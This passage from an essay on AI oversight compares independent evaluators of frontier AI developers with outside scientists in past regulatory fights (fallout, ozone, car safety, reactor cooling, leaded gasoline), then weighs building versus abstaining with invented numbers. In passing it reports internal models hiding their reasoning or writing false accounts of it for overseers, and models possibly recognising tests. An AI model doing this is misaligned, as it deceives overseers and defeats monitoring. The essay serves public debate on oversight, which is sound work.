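Evaluators can reply that they already criticize developers in public. METR did so in its reviews of Anthropic, and Apollo did so over its access at OpenAI. METR has not visibly lost access as a result. Anthropic gave it more access in October 2026, months after a harsh review, and OpenAI signed an agreement with it eleven days after METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold.

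This is good evidence that developers don't simply dictate what evaluators publish, and it suggests that companies value METR's credibility enough to tolerate criticism. METR was even free to say how heavily Anthropic had redacted its November study.

But a badly biased system can still produce some criticism. Gujarat's auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the particle limit, and someone who read only those reports might have thought the system was working. Readers of METR's reviews likewise can't see what criticism it softened, and METR has admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of its wording and redactions at OpenAI.

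The criticism so far has also done developers fairly little harm, because METR still agreed that the risk was low. A company would have much more reason to resist an evaluator who concluded that it should stop using its best model. No evaluator has publicly told Anthropic or OpenAI to stop using a model.

A developer could test for smaller effects now by giving the same private evidence to METR and to a team with no hope of future access, no donors who own the developer's shares and no staff looking for jobs there. If both teams rated the problems about equally severe, critics would have less reason to suspect METR of leniency. If METR consistently rated them less severe, its published criticism would be weak evidence that it is independent.

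## What outside scientists and watchdogs achieved in other industries

METR and Apollo Research study companies that hold most of the evidence and can deny them access. Scientists, lawyers and campaigners have faced the same problem in other industries, and some of them helped win binding rules. Five cases show how they did it and how much other people and events contributed.

### Baby teeth and the test ban

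Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance with a half-life of about 29 years. It falls onto pasture with the rain, passes into cows' milk, and settles in children's bones because it behaves like calcium.

The US government measured it first. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear weapons program, began a secret study called Project Sunshine. Its researchers gathered bone samples from infants in several countries, mostly without the parents' knowledge, according to *Collecting data on a global scale* (de Chadarevian, 2024). The AEC began to release its data only after Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, contaminated a wide area of the Pacific.

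In December 1958 a group of scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting their own evidence by asking families for children's baby teeth, which preserve a record of the strontium a child absorbed around birth. The US Public Health Service helped pay for the survey. Louise Reiss, the physician who ran it, published the first results, based on 20,439 teeth, in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* in 1961. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) reports that children born in 1954 had absorbed far more strontium than those born in 1951.

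Popular accounts exaggerate what the baby tooth survey did. UNC's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* credits the 1963 test ban partly to the finding that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium in their teeth as those born in 1950. But children shed these teeth at about seven, so nobody could have known that figure until around 1970. The evidence available when the ban was signed showed roughly a 14-fold rise between children born in 1949 and those born in 1957.

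The survey probably strengthened support for a treaty that President Kennedy already wanted. When he announced the treaty in Kennedy (1963), *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, he gave fallout as the second of four reasons, after easing tension with the Soviet Union, and didn't mention the survey. He also recalled that President Eisenhower had proposed a limited ban in 1959. But Reiss's son remembers Kennedy telephoning his mother about the research, and de Chadarevian thinks the survey did more than the United Nations' reports on radiation to turn American opinion.

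Other scientists worked in private. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the atomic bomb project in 1944, helped organize the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists began meeting in 1957. Jerome Wiesner attended one in Moscow shortly before he became Kennedy's science adviser. In 1962, Pugwash scientists proposed automatic stations to detect underground tests, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea. The two governments still couldn't agree on inspections, so they left underground tests legal.

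Kennedy explained that the treaty banned "only those tests that we ourselves can police" from a distance. The average strontium level in baby teeth fell by half within four years, according to History News Network's *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* (2021). But both countries kept developing nuclear weapons through underground tests for decades. The treaty greatly reduced the harm that outsiders had measured and did much less to reduce the danger of nuclear war.

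### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. They argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, and that a single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. They didn't need manufacturers' data because the British scientist James Lovelock had already measured CFCs in ordinary air and found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there.

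DuPont had almost a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat, but asked the government to wait two or three years for that research. Consumers acted sooner, and in 1975 the household products company Johnson Wax announced that it would drop CFCs from its sprays. Other companies followed, and the government then phased out most spray cans that used CFCs.

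The pressure eased in the early 1980s, when the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

British scientists' discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue. The next year, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. In September 1986 DuPont supported a worldwide limit, though it still saw no immediate hazard. It said manufacturers could introduce substitutes within about five years if they had an incentive. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production. DuPont announced a complete phaseout in March 1988, within a week of a report that ozone was already disappearing over the Northern Hemisphere.

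DuPont's leaders said they had simply followed the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe think profit also mattered. CFCs earned little by then, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. Customers wouldn't pay that much as long as they could buy CFCs, so DuPont needed a law to create the market. It had already patented a process for making the leading substitute in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. It also feared that the United States would otherwise impose stricter rules on American companies alone.

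Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Outside scientists discovered the danger and created the pressure for a treaty. Governments found it much easier to agree once the largest manufacturer expected to benefit.

### Ralph Nader and the crash testers

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He argued that carmakers sold cars they knew to be dangerous and blamed drivers for the resulting deaths. He built his case from public sources: lawsuits, patents and engineers' technical papers. Doctors and engineers had shown years earlier that seat belts and padded interiors could save people in crashes.

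General Motors made Nader famous by hiring private detectives to look into his personal life. The company's president apologized to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966, and that September President Johnson signed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for cars. No one in either house of Congress had voted against it. Senators had begun holding hearings on car safety before his book appeared, at a time when about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year.

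Nader wasn't right about everything. His most famous target was the Chevrolet Corvair, but in 1972 the new federal safety agency found that the early models handled no worse than similar cars.

American insurers later added a second kind of outside pressure. Their research institute buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes ratings, so a carmaker can't refuse the test or edit the results. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which just the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only 3 of the first 11 luxury models earned a good or acceptable rating, and carmakers soon redesigned many models. Insurers pay for these tests because safer cars reduce their claims, so they gain from accurate results.

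Deaths per mile driven have fallen by about four-fifths since 1966. Safer cars explain much of the decline, but better roads, seat belt laws and campaigns against drunk driving also helped.

### The reactor cooling hearings

A nuclear reactor's fuel stays dangerously hot even after the reactor shuts down, so every plant needs an emergency system to cool the core if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water failed to reach the model core. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, responded with interim safety rules.

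The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, attacked those rules as inadequate. It had no reactor to experiment on and depended on the government's tests. But citizens' groups had a legal right to oppose the license for a new plant, and in 1971 a licensing board said it didn't know enough about emergency cooling to approve more applications. The AEC then agreed to hold national hearings.

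The hearings began in January 1972. Sixty citizens' groups took part, and the Union of Concerned Scientists provided their technical expertise (Ford and Kendall, 1974). They faced four reactor manufacturers, eighteen utility companies and a hearing board made up of AEC employees. But they could obtain documents and cross-examine witnesses, and scientists from the government's own laboratories admitted under questioning that they shared some of the critics' doubts.

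In December 1973 the AEC tightened the rules, including by lowering the maximum temperature that the fuel's metal casing was allowed to reach in an accident. The next year, Congress abolished the AEC and gave responsibility for safety to a separate regulator. The hearings had damaged the AEC's reputation, but Congress also wanted to reorganize energy policy after the oil crisis.

### Leaded gasoline

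In 1923, General Motors began selling gasoline with a lead compound added to stop engines from knocking. The company paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study whether the exhaust was safe. By August 1924, the bureau had agreed to submit its papers for "comment, criticism, and approval" to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). Anthropic had a similar veto over METR's October 2026 review but didn't use it.

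That October, lead killed five of the 49 workers at a processing plant in New Jersey and seriously poisoned 35 others. New York City and several states banned leaded gasoline. The surgeon general called a conference in May 1925, at which the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust would slowly poison the public. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of leading scientists investigated.

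The industry won the argument anyway. Its executives presented leaded gasoline as essential to progress and falsely claimed that no alternative existed, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. The committee examined 252 men over a few months and found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the product. It also warned that such a short study could miss harm that developed slowly, and it urged the government to continue the research. The government left that work to Ethyl, and sales resumed.

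For decades afterward, nearly all the money for research on lead came from industry. According to Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998), most of it went to Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe found lead in people who didn't work with it and concluded that lead was naturally present in the human body.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the mistake while trying to determine the age of the earth. Lead from his surroundings kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. He then found much more lead near the surface of the ocean than in deep water. According to Caltech, snow on a remote California mountain contained the same mixture of lead isotopes as the air in Los Angeles and gasoline sold in San Diego. In 1965 Patterson estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their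 preindustrial ancestors.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper and recommended publication, so that Patterson would "display these faults" in public. By Patterson's account, visitors from Ethyl offered him money for research that would help the company. After he turned them down, he lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. The institute had paid for his ocean study, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Clair C. Patterson*.

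In December 1973, the government limited lead in gasoline to protect health. Two officials at the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had drafted the rule. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009), they recall that they deliberately avoided relying on Patterson's findings. They couldn't tie those findings to a specific amount of lead in gasoline, and they feared that industry would discredit him in court and get the rule struck down. They relied instead on a wide range of newer studies, especially of lead in children's blood and in the dust around them.

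Other people had to act too. Congress had passed the Clean Air Act in 1970. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, won a court order giving the EPA 30 days to decide. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to install, so oil companies would have to sell unleaded gasoline anyway. While Hanson was working on the rule, a lobbyist for a lead company offered him a job at a much higher salary.

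The courts upheld the rule in 1976. By about 2000, the share of young American children with high levels of lead in their blood had fallen by 98%, mostly because gasoline contained less lead.

### The conditions for success

The table separates the 1925 failure on leaded gasoline from the later success. The dates run from an important public warning to the first binding rule.

| Case | Evidence outsiders could get | Who could act | Visible disaster | Substitute | Help from insiders |
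|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout, 1954–1963 | Strontium in teeth and milk | Governments, by treaty | Castle Bravo | Underground tests | Presidential advisers |
| Ozone, 1974–1987 | CFCs and ozone in the air | Governments, by treaty | The ozone hole | New chemicals | DuPont's scientists |
| Cars, 1965–1966 | Lawsuits, patents, road deaths | Congress | No single event | Seat belts, safer interiors | Engineers' papers |
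| Reactors, 1971–1973 | Official tests and testimony | The AEC | None | Stricter operating limits | Government scientists |
| Leaded gasoline, 1925 | Sudden poisoning, but not slow harm | No federal agency with clear authority | Factory deaths | Denied by industry | Doubts kept private |
| Leaded gasoline, 1965–1973 | Lead in oceans, snow, dust and blood | The EPA | None | Unleaded gasoline | EPA officials |

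The two attempts to control leaded gasoline are the most useful comparison, because the product was the same. The critics of 1925 had a disaster, newspaper coverage and some of the country's best experts on their side, but they could not measure slow poisoning, and no federal agency had a clear duty to prevent it. In 1973 there had been no new disaster, but outsiders had the measurements, the EPA had the authority, and carmakers needed unleaded gasoline. This suggests that a disaster helps less than good evidence, a regulator with power, and an industry that can afford to change, although the environmental movement had also made the public much less trusting of industry by then.

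Insiders mattered most when they spoke openly. In the 1920s Frederick Flinn, who studied leaded gasoline for Ethyl, wrote to a federal official that he was convinced it posed some hazard, but asked the official to keep the remark confidential. The government scientists at the reactor hearings, by contrast, had to answer questions in public.

### The warnings nobody remembers

These five cases can't show how often outsiders succeed. Historians and campaigners tell stories that ended in a treaty or a law. They have less reason to record warnings that everyone ignored, and they tend to forget warnings that turned out to be wrong. An estimate of an AI evaluator's chances based on these cases would probably be too optimistic.

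The case of leaded gasoline partly corrects for this, because it was a failure for forty years. A historian writing in 1960 might have called the 1925 dispute a false alarm that science had settled. The delay harmed the intelligence of millions of children and contributed to early deaths among adults, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

The 1925 committee also shows how a careful report can do damage. Its members were independent and honest about the limits of their study, but industry got the permission it wanted and the government ignored their request for more research. METR takes a similar risk each time it agrees that Anthropic's models pose little danger while calling the company's evidence inadequate.

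### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Outsiders can measure part of the danger by testing public models. Victims of an attack also have their own evidence, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Companies that host websites and software could pool their records of attacks by AI agents without any developer's permission, much as parents in St. Louis pooled their children's teeth so that scientists could measure nuclear fallout.

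The European Commission can fine developers and restrict their models, but American state laws carry small penalties and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. The attack on Hugging Face was visible, but it killed nobody and has not yet led to a federal law.

Insider help may be the condition that AI meets best. Current and former employees of frontier companies have signed an open letter, spoken to journalists and testified to the British Parliament. Current employees risk dismissal if they speak out, so a hearing like the one in 1972 would help by requiring them to answer questions they might not dare to raise themselves.

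AI has no good substitute. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell something more profitable, but no AI developer has an obvious way to earn more from slower progress. LawZero hopes to build a safer kind of AI but hasn't finished it. Developers can replace particular practices, such as a training method that encourages cheating, more easily than they can replace AI itself. Some developers would also gain from rules that bind less careful rivals, which makes alliances like the one over ozone possible.

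The test ban shows the risk of accepting a partial ban in place of a full one. The treaty let governments go on testing bombs underground, and a law that restricted only the release of dangerous models would similarly let companies go on building and using them internally.

### Where the comparison fails

Even the fastest of these reforms would be slow for AI. At the rate METR has measured, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow about sixfold in the nine months between Nader's book and the car safety law, and more than 200-fold in the two and a half years that the reactor dispute took. Regulators would need the power to respond to new models without waiting for a new law each time.

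The evidence is also harder to get. Anyone with the right instrument could measure ozone or lead, but only a developer can show outsiders its internal models. The reactor critics had a similar problem and solved part of it with a legal right to documents and witnesses, which they had because each new plant needed a license that they could oppose. American developers need no federal license to train a model, so AI critics have no comparable way to force a hearing and would have to persuade Congress to hold one.

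Finally, most of these harms built up gradually, so critics could count the damage and governments could still reduce it. If an AI system escaped human control, people might not be able to regain it. Reactor safety is again the closest case, because the critics were trying to prevent an accident that had not yet happened. They could learn from failed tests of the cooling system, as AI evaluators can learn from incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. But a weak model's behavior may be a poor guide to how a much stronger model would behave.

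Even in nuclear power, experts prepared for a different accident from the one that happened. The hearings on emergency cooling concentrated on breaks in large pipes. In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*, challenged the official study that the government was using to argue that reactors were safe. Two years later a small valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments and turned most of it off, and part of the core melted.

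## The questions that decide between building and abstaining

The Union of Concerned Scientists influenced nuclear safety without building a reactor. People who want similar influence over AI could also found or join a developer. Whether they should do so depends mostly on five questions that informed people still dispute.

### Whether rivals would replace a developer that stopped

The most common defense of building is that somebody else would do it anyway. Carlsmith thinks this is the only viable reason for anyone to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with today's knowledge. He puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he doesn't think the medical and economic benefits alone justify the risk.

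Dickens (2026), in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, challenges that defense. Dickens wants one frontier company, no matter which, to close and announce that it doesn't want to build something that could kill everyone. Governments could hardly ignore a company that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. At least three developers have suggested that they might prefer to slow down but that rivals would race ahead, and a shutdown would show those developers that somebody was willing to stop. Dickens doubts a shutdown would produce good regulation by itself, but thinks it would work better than racing while doing some safety research.

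Many readers of *A frontier AI company should shut down* on the forum LessWrong disagreed. One imagined a rival's chief executive telling investors, the day after the shutdown, that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had closed, and that his own company had a new safety technique. Another expected the US government to demand the company's weights, chips and research, and perhaps give them to a military contractor. A third put the odds of that at about even, and doubted that the government could assemble an equally good team.

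One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought most people would see a shutdown on safety grounds as a failing company's excuse, unless the company was OpenAI or Anthropic. Another feared that a shutdown would turn executives, researchers and politicians against AI safety, as Sam Altman's dismissal had done on a smaller scale. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. If a board voted to close a developer, its employees might continue the work elsewhere.

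Rivals could replace some parts of Anthropic much faster than others. Customers could switch to OpenAI or Google within days. A competitor would probably match Anthropic's best model within months. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could rent the chips it uses to other developers, which would speed those developers up. But nobody would have to continue its alignment research or host METR's staff.

American companies and officials also fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That is a better argument against stopping for years than against stopping for a few months. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

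Several readers asked why a company would have to close when it could stop training new models, keep selling its old ones and spend the income on safety research. This would cost less than closing and be harder to mistake for bankruptcy, but the income wouldn't last. At the rate of progress METR has measured, rivals' models would within a year handle tasks about ten times as long as the company's could, and customers would leave.

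A milder proposal was for Anthropic to stop pretraining new models and only improve its existing ones. The reader who suggested it warned that the company might then rely more on reinforcement learning, which seems to encourage the most worrying behavior.

The skeptics are probably right that rivals would catch up in capability within months. The political effect of a leading developer stopping is much harder to predict, because none has ever done it. If Anthropic halted training for six months and, in response, either OpenAI and Google cut back their own or Congress passed a law, defenders of building would have to take Dickens's proposal seriously. If OpenAI and Google instead hired Anthropic's researchers and rented its chips, Dickens would lose the main argument for closing.

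### How much one more developer speeds up the rest

Even if rivals would eventually build the same systems, an extra developer might make them do it sooner. Amodei concedes that leading the field accelerates it. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as running two races, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety practices, and drawing its rivals into both. If the best safety practices so far are badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, the gains in safety don't justify the acceleration. Carlsmith gives more weight to what Anthropic can do with its position, such as publishing alarming evidence about its own models. He judges that this outweighs the harm from extra competition, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

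Neither of them estimates the speedup, and no reliable estimate seems to exist. As an invented example, suppose five equal developers are 16 months from building a dangerous system, and each contributes a fifth of the progress without duplicating the others' work. If one of them had never existed, the other four would move at 80% of the speed and take 20 months. The fifth developer's work would therefore leave the world four fewer months to prepare.

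The true figure could be much lower, because developers often make the same discoveries independently. Advanced chips are also scarce, so a company that buys them may leave fewer for its rivals. But the figure could be higher if a successful newcomer frightens its rivals into spending more or persuades investors to put more money into the whole industry.

Outsiders can't tell from release dates whether Anthropic has sped up OpenAI, because a release that looks like a response to a rival may have been planned months earlier. Internal documents, disclosed through a lawsuit or legislative inquiry, would be better evidence. If they showed that OpenAI had repeatedly moved up its training runs because of Anthropic, supporters of building should raise their estimate of the harm it does. If they showed that OpenAI had always been limited by its supply of chips, critics should lower theirs.

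### Whether knowledge or agreement is the main obstacle

Developers may fail to make powerful AI safe because nobody knows how, or because no company will accept the cost and delay unless the others do too. People who blame ignorance have reason to want more alignment research, some of it on the strongest models, while those who blame competition have reason to want laws and treaties.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Some internal models have hidden their reasoning completely or written a false account of it to satisfy the people watching them. An agreement to use the best available safeguards would not be enough if those safeguards don't work.

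Others think the companies' main problem is that they can't trust one another. According to Axios, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Lawfare notes that no laboratory paused when a six-month pause was called for in 2023, because none could be confident that the others would.

Competition among frontier AI developers resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Every developer would prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But each gains by racing whatever the others do, so they all race. A binding agreement to slow down would make everyone better off.

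Carlsmith thinks the comparison fails for part of the industry. Some developers seem to want to go ahead even if everybody else stops, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, and another company's restraint won't change their behavior. Only a government could restrain them. On this view, a careful company that stops alone gives up its influence without getting the cooperation that would make the sacrifice worthwhile.

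An agreement needs technical knowledge as well. Lawfare quotes one of Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause, which is that well-resourced laboratories in several countries can each verify that the others have stopped. Anthropic offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But training runs are harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, because a training run looks much like any other use of a data center. A way to distinguish training runs from those other uses would make an agreement easier to reach, and researchers don't need a frontier model to find one.

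Carlsmith concludes that people should work on both problems, since a pause is useful mainly for the research done during it. That seems right for the field as a whole, but agreement would clearly be the bigger obstacle if outside researchers found that a known method made models much safer and that developers had left it out because it delayed their releases. The training delays of 2026 may instead provide evidence that research is the bigger obstacle. If Anthropic's staff spend six extra weeks on alignment and still can't tell whether the next model is behaving well or merely recognizes their tests, a treaty that gave everyone six more weeks wouldn't help much.

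### How much time is left and whom it favors

Amodei estimated in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet between March and September 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect before then, but the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. If Amodei is right, Anthropic's staff can improve the models that matter, while a campaigner who starts drafting a bill now will probably be too late.

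Laws may also have little effect after a certain point. According to Fudan University's analysis of Anthropic's June 2026 call for a possible pause, the company is concerned that AI systems that develop their own successors could improve too fast for governments to intervene.

However, governments can sometimes act without a new law. *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the United States used an export control directive to force Anthropic's leading model offline three days after its June launch. No evaluator or safety team has acted on a released model so quickly. Short timelines therefore favor outsiders who advise officials with existing powers, such as those at the European AI Office, over outsiders trying to create new powers.

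Insiders can't always act quickly either. Anthropic's leaders can delay a training run tomorrow, but new researchers need time to learn the systems and earn their colleagues' trust before they have much influence. Even senior employees can influence only their own company's models, so acting quickly inside Anthropic is of limited use if the most dangerous system is likely to come from another company.

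If five or ten years were left, legislation would look much more promising. Legislators could pass a weak law, see how companies evaded it, and strengthen it, as they have begun to do with state AI laws. Voluntary safeguards would also have more time to erode under commercial pressure. An outsider who expects a lot of time should still have a bill ready in case there is less.

The case for working inside a developer would be stronger if one revealed that its models were doing nearly all of its research before any government could effectively monitor it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act within weeks of another serious incident, people who think legislators are always too slow would have to reconsider.

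### Whether refusing to build adds credibility

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry shouldn't be allowed to regulate itself, and that Amodei in particular shouldn't decide how fast it moves. Karpf accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei made this point when Anthropic was winning the commercial race. The company was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's call for a way to slow AI wasn't genuine, and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

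People who refuse to build AI don't face this suspicion in the same way. They have no product to promote and can demand a halt without explaining why they are still training models. Carlsmith worried that taking a job at Anthropic would change how the public heard his warnings, and that people would read his decision as an endorsement of the company. He negotiated the right to publish without its approval on subjects other than his work there.

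But participants know more, and a warning is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. The signers of the July 2026 open letter on pacing AI included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Legislators can't easily dismiss these scientists as ignorant of the technology, as they might a campaigner.

Refusing to build frontier AI makes someone's motives more credible, but not their factual claims. The effect is strongest when refusing requires a sacrifice. A researcher who resigns from OpenAI and gives up valuable shares shows that their fear of AI is sincere, while a campaigner who was never offered such a job shows much less by staying out. An evaluator who refuses to build AI but takes money from a developer's employees may also gain little trust.

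Former employees have some of both kinds of credibility, though their knowledge soon goes out of date. This credibility may be why British MPs wanted to hear from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety. Someone could therefore combine the two choices by working at a developer for a few years, then leaving and speaking publicly.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether refusing to build makes a warning more credible. They could show legislators' staff the same warning, attributed at random to an AI company's chief executive, a current employee, a former employee or an academic, and ask whether it made them more likely to support a law. If the academic persuaded no more people than the executive, refusing to build would be adding little credibility with that audience.

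### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how these disputes affect the choice. Suppose a group of experienced researchers can either found a frontier developer or work outside, for example by helping to write and pass a law. The table traces each option through the four links of leverage, using only invented numbers.

| Invented input | Founding a developer | Working outside |
|---|---|---|
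| Chance that the work produces a useful finding or demand | 80% | 60% |
| Chance that it reaches someone who can decide | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that the decision changes | 50% | 20% |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe if the decision changes | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| Expected benefit | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Harm from added competition | 0.2 points | None |
| Net effect | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

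The developer does better on the first three links because its founders can run larger experiments and make the decisions themselves. The outsiders do better on the fourth because a law would bind every company, while the developer's choices mostly affect its own models and the few practices that rivals copy. Multiplying the four values gives the developer 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4 points and the outsiders 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.3 points.

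The harm can be estimated from the earlier example, in which a fifth developer sped up AI development by four months. If rivals would have caused half of this speedup anyway, the developer is responsible for two months. If each lost month raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the harm is 0.2 points, which is enough to make working outside the better option.

The advantage is easy to reverse. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

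| Input | Value used | Founding a developer becomes better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the speedup that rivals would have caused anyway | 50% | Above 75% |
| Harm from each lost month | 0.1 points | Below 0.05 points |
| Chance that outsiders change the decision | 20% | Below about 13% |
| Effect of the outsiders' law | 5 points | Below about 3.3 points |
| Effect of the developer's decision | 1 point | Above 1.25 points |

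The result also depends on timing, because the calculation assumes that the law takes effect before the danger arrives. If the chance of that is only 50%, the outsiders' benefit falls to 0.15 points and founding a developer is better. On the other hand, refusing to build could make the outsiders more credible. If that raised their chance of changing the decision from 20% to 30%, their benefit would be 0.45 points, more than the developer's even if extra competition did no harm.

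Nobody knows the real values precisely enough to choose between 0.2 and 0.3. The calculation is more useful for finding out why two people disagree. If one person thinks rivals would replace 90% of a developer's speedup and another thinks they would replace 30%, both can reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

The numbers may also depend on which decisions people have in mind. A safety team might well have an even chance of getting a cheap safeguard adopted. But Carlsmith is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing good at a crippling cost to its business, and 50% is probably far too high for decisions like those. The developer's overall effect could even be negative if its safety work mainly reassured the public about dangerous models. Outsiders can also do harm, for example by winning a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws.

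### Why one person's best choice may differ from the field's

Joining a developer is a different decision from founding one. A company with thousands of employees will compete about as hard whether or not it hires one more safety researcher, so most of the harms and benefits of founding a developer don't apply. Whether to join depends on the particular job and what the candidate would otherwise do.

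As a rough rule, Carlsmith expects a new employee to strengthen whatever a company already does, so joining a harmful company usually does harm. But a particular job can have the opposite effect. He believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, yet says his decision to join doesn't depend on that belief, because he knows safety researchers who seem to do good at worse companies. The argument applies better to someone hired to look for deception than to someone hired to make training faster. It also deserves skepticism because it is convenient for anyone who wants a well-paid job at a developer.

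The right choice can also depend on a person's skills. An expert in training large models may have few ways to use that knowledge outside a developer. A lawyer who can draft a bill may be one of hundreds at a large company but the only one at a small nonprofit. The two could be right to choose different routes even if they agreed about every risk.

The value to the field of one more person on a route depends on how many people are already there. Suppose a new law requires five audits a year, each needing ten specialists, and only 20 qualified specialists work outside the developers. Ten more would make a third audit possible. If 50 were already available, the next ten would add much less. The average auditor might do the same amount of good in both cases, but someone choosing a job should care about the difference one more auditor makes.

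Career advice can therefore defeat itself if everyone follows it. If every safety researcher went to Anthropic because it seemed the best place to work, the company would have more of them than it could use well, and few people would be left outside to check its claims. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too large a share of safety researchers. This could lead them to think alike, make them reluctant to criticize the company, and leave the field badly exposed if Anthropic fails. He decided to join anyway because he thought it was the best place to do his particular work.

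The concentration of talent also complicates a thought experiment that Carlsmith uses to illustrate his favorable view of Anthropic. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without the company. But as he points out, a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be strengthening METR or AISI, and others might be making OpenAI's models safer or more powerful.

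The routes also make one another more useful. Outside researchers need someone inside a developer to try their methods on real models. Insiders who want to delay a release have a stronger case if a regulator might punish the company for going ahead. Regulators, in turn, need evaluators who can tell them what to look for. If all the safety-minded staff left the developers in protest, outsiders would lose the people most likely to answer their questions.

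Even the value of a shutdown would depend on other people's work. A developer that closed to warn the world might hold governments' attention for only a few weeks. The shutdown would achieve much more if researchers had already worked out how to verify a pause and campaigners had a bill or treaty ready for governments to adopt.
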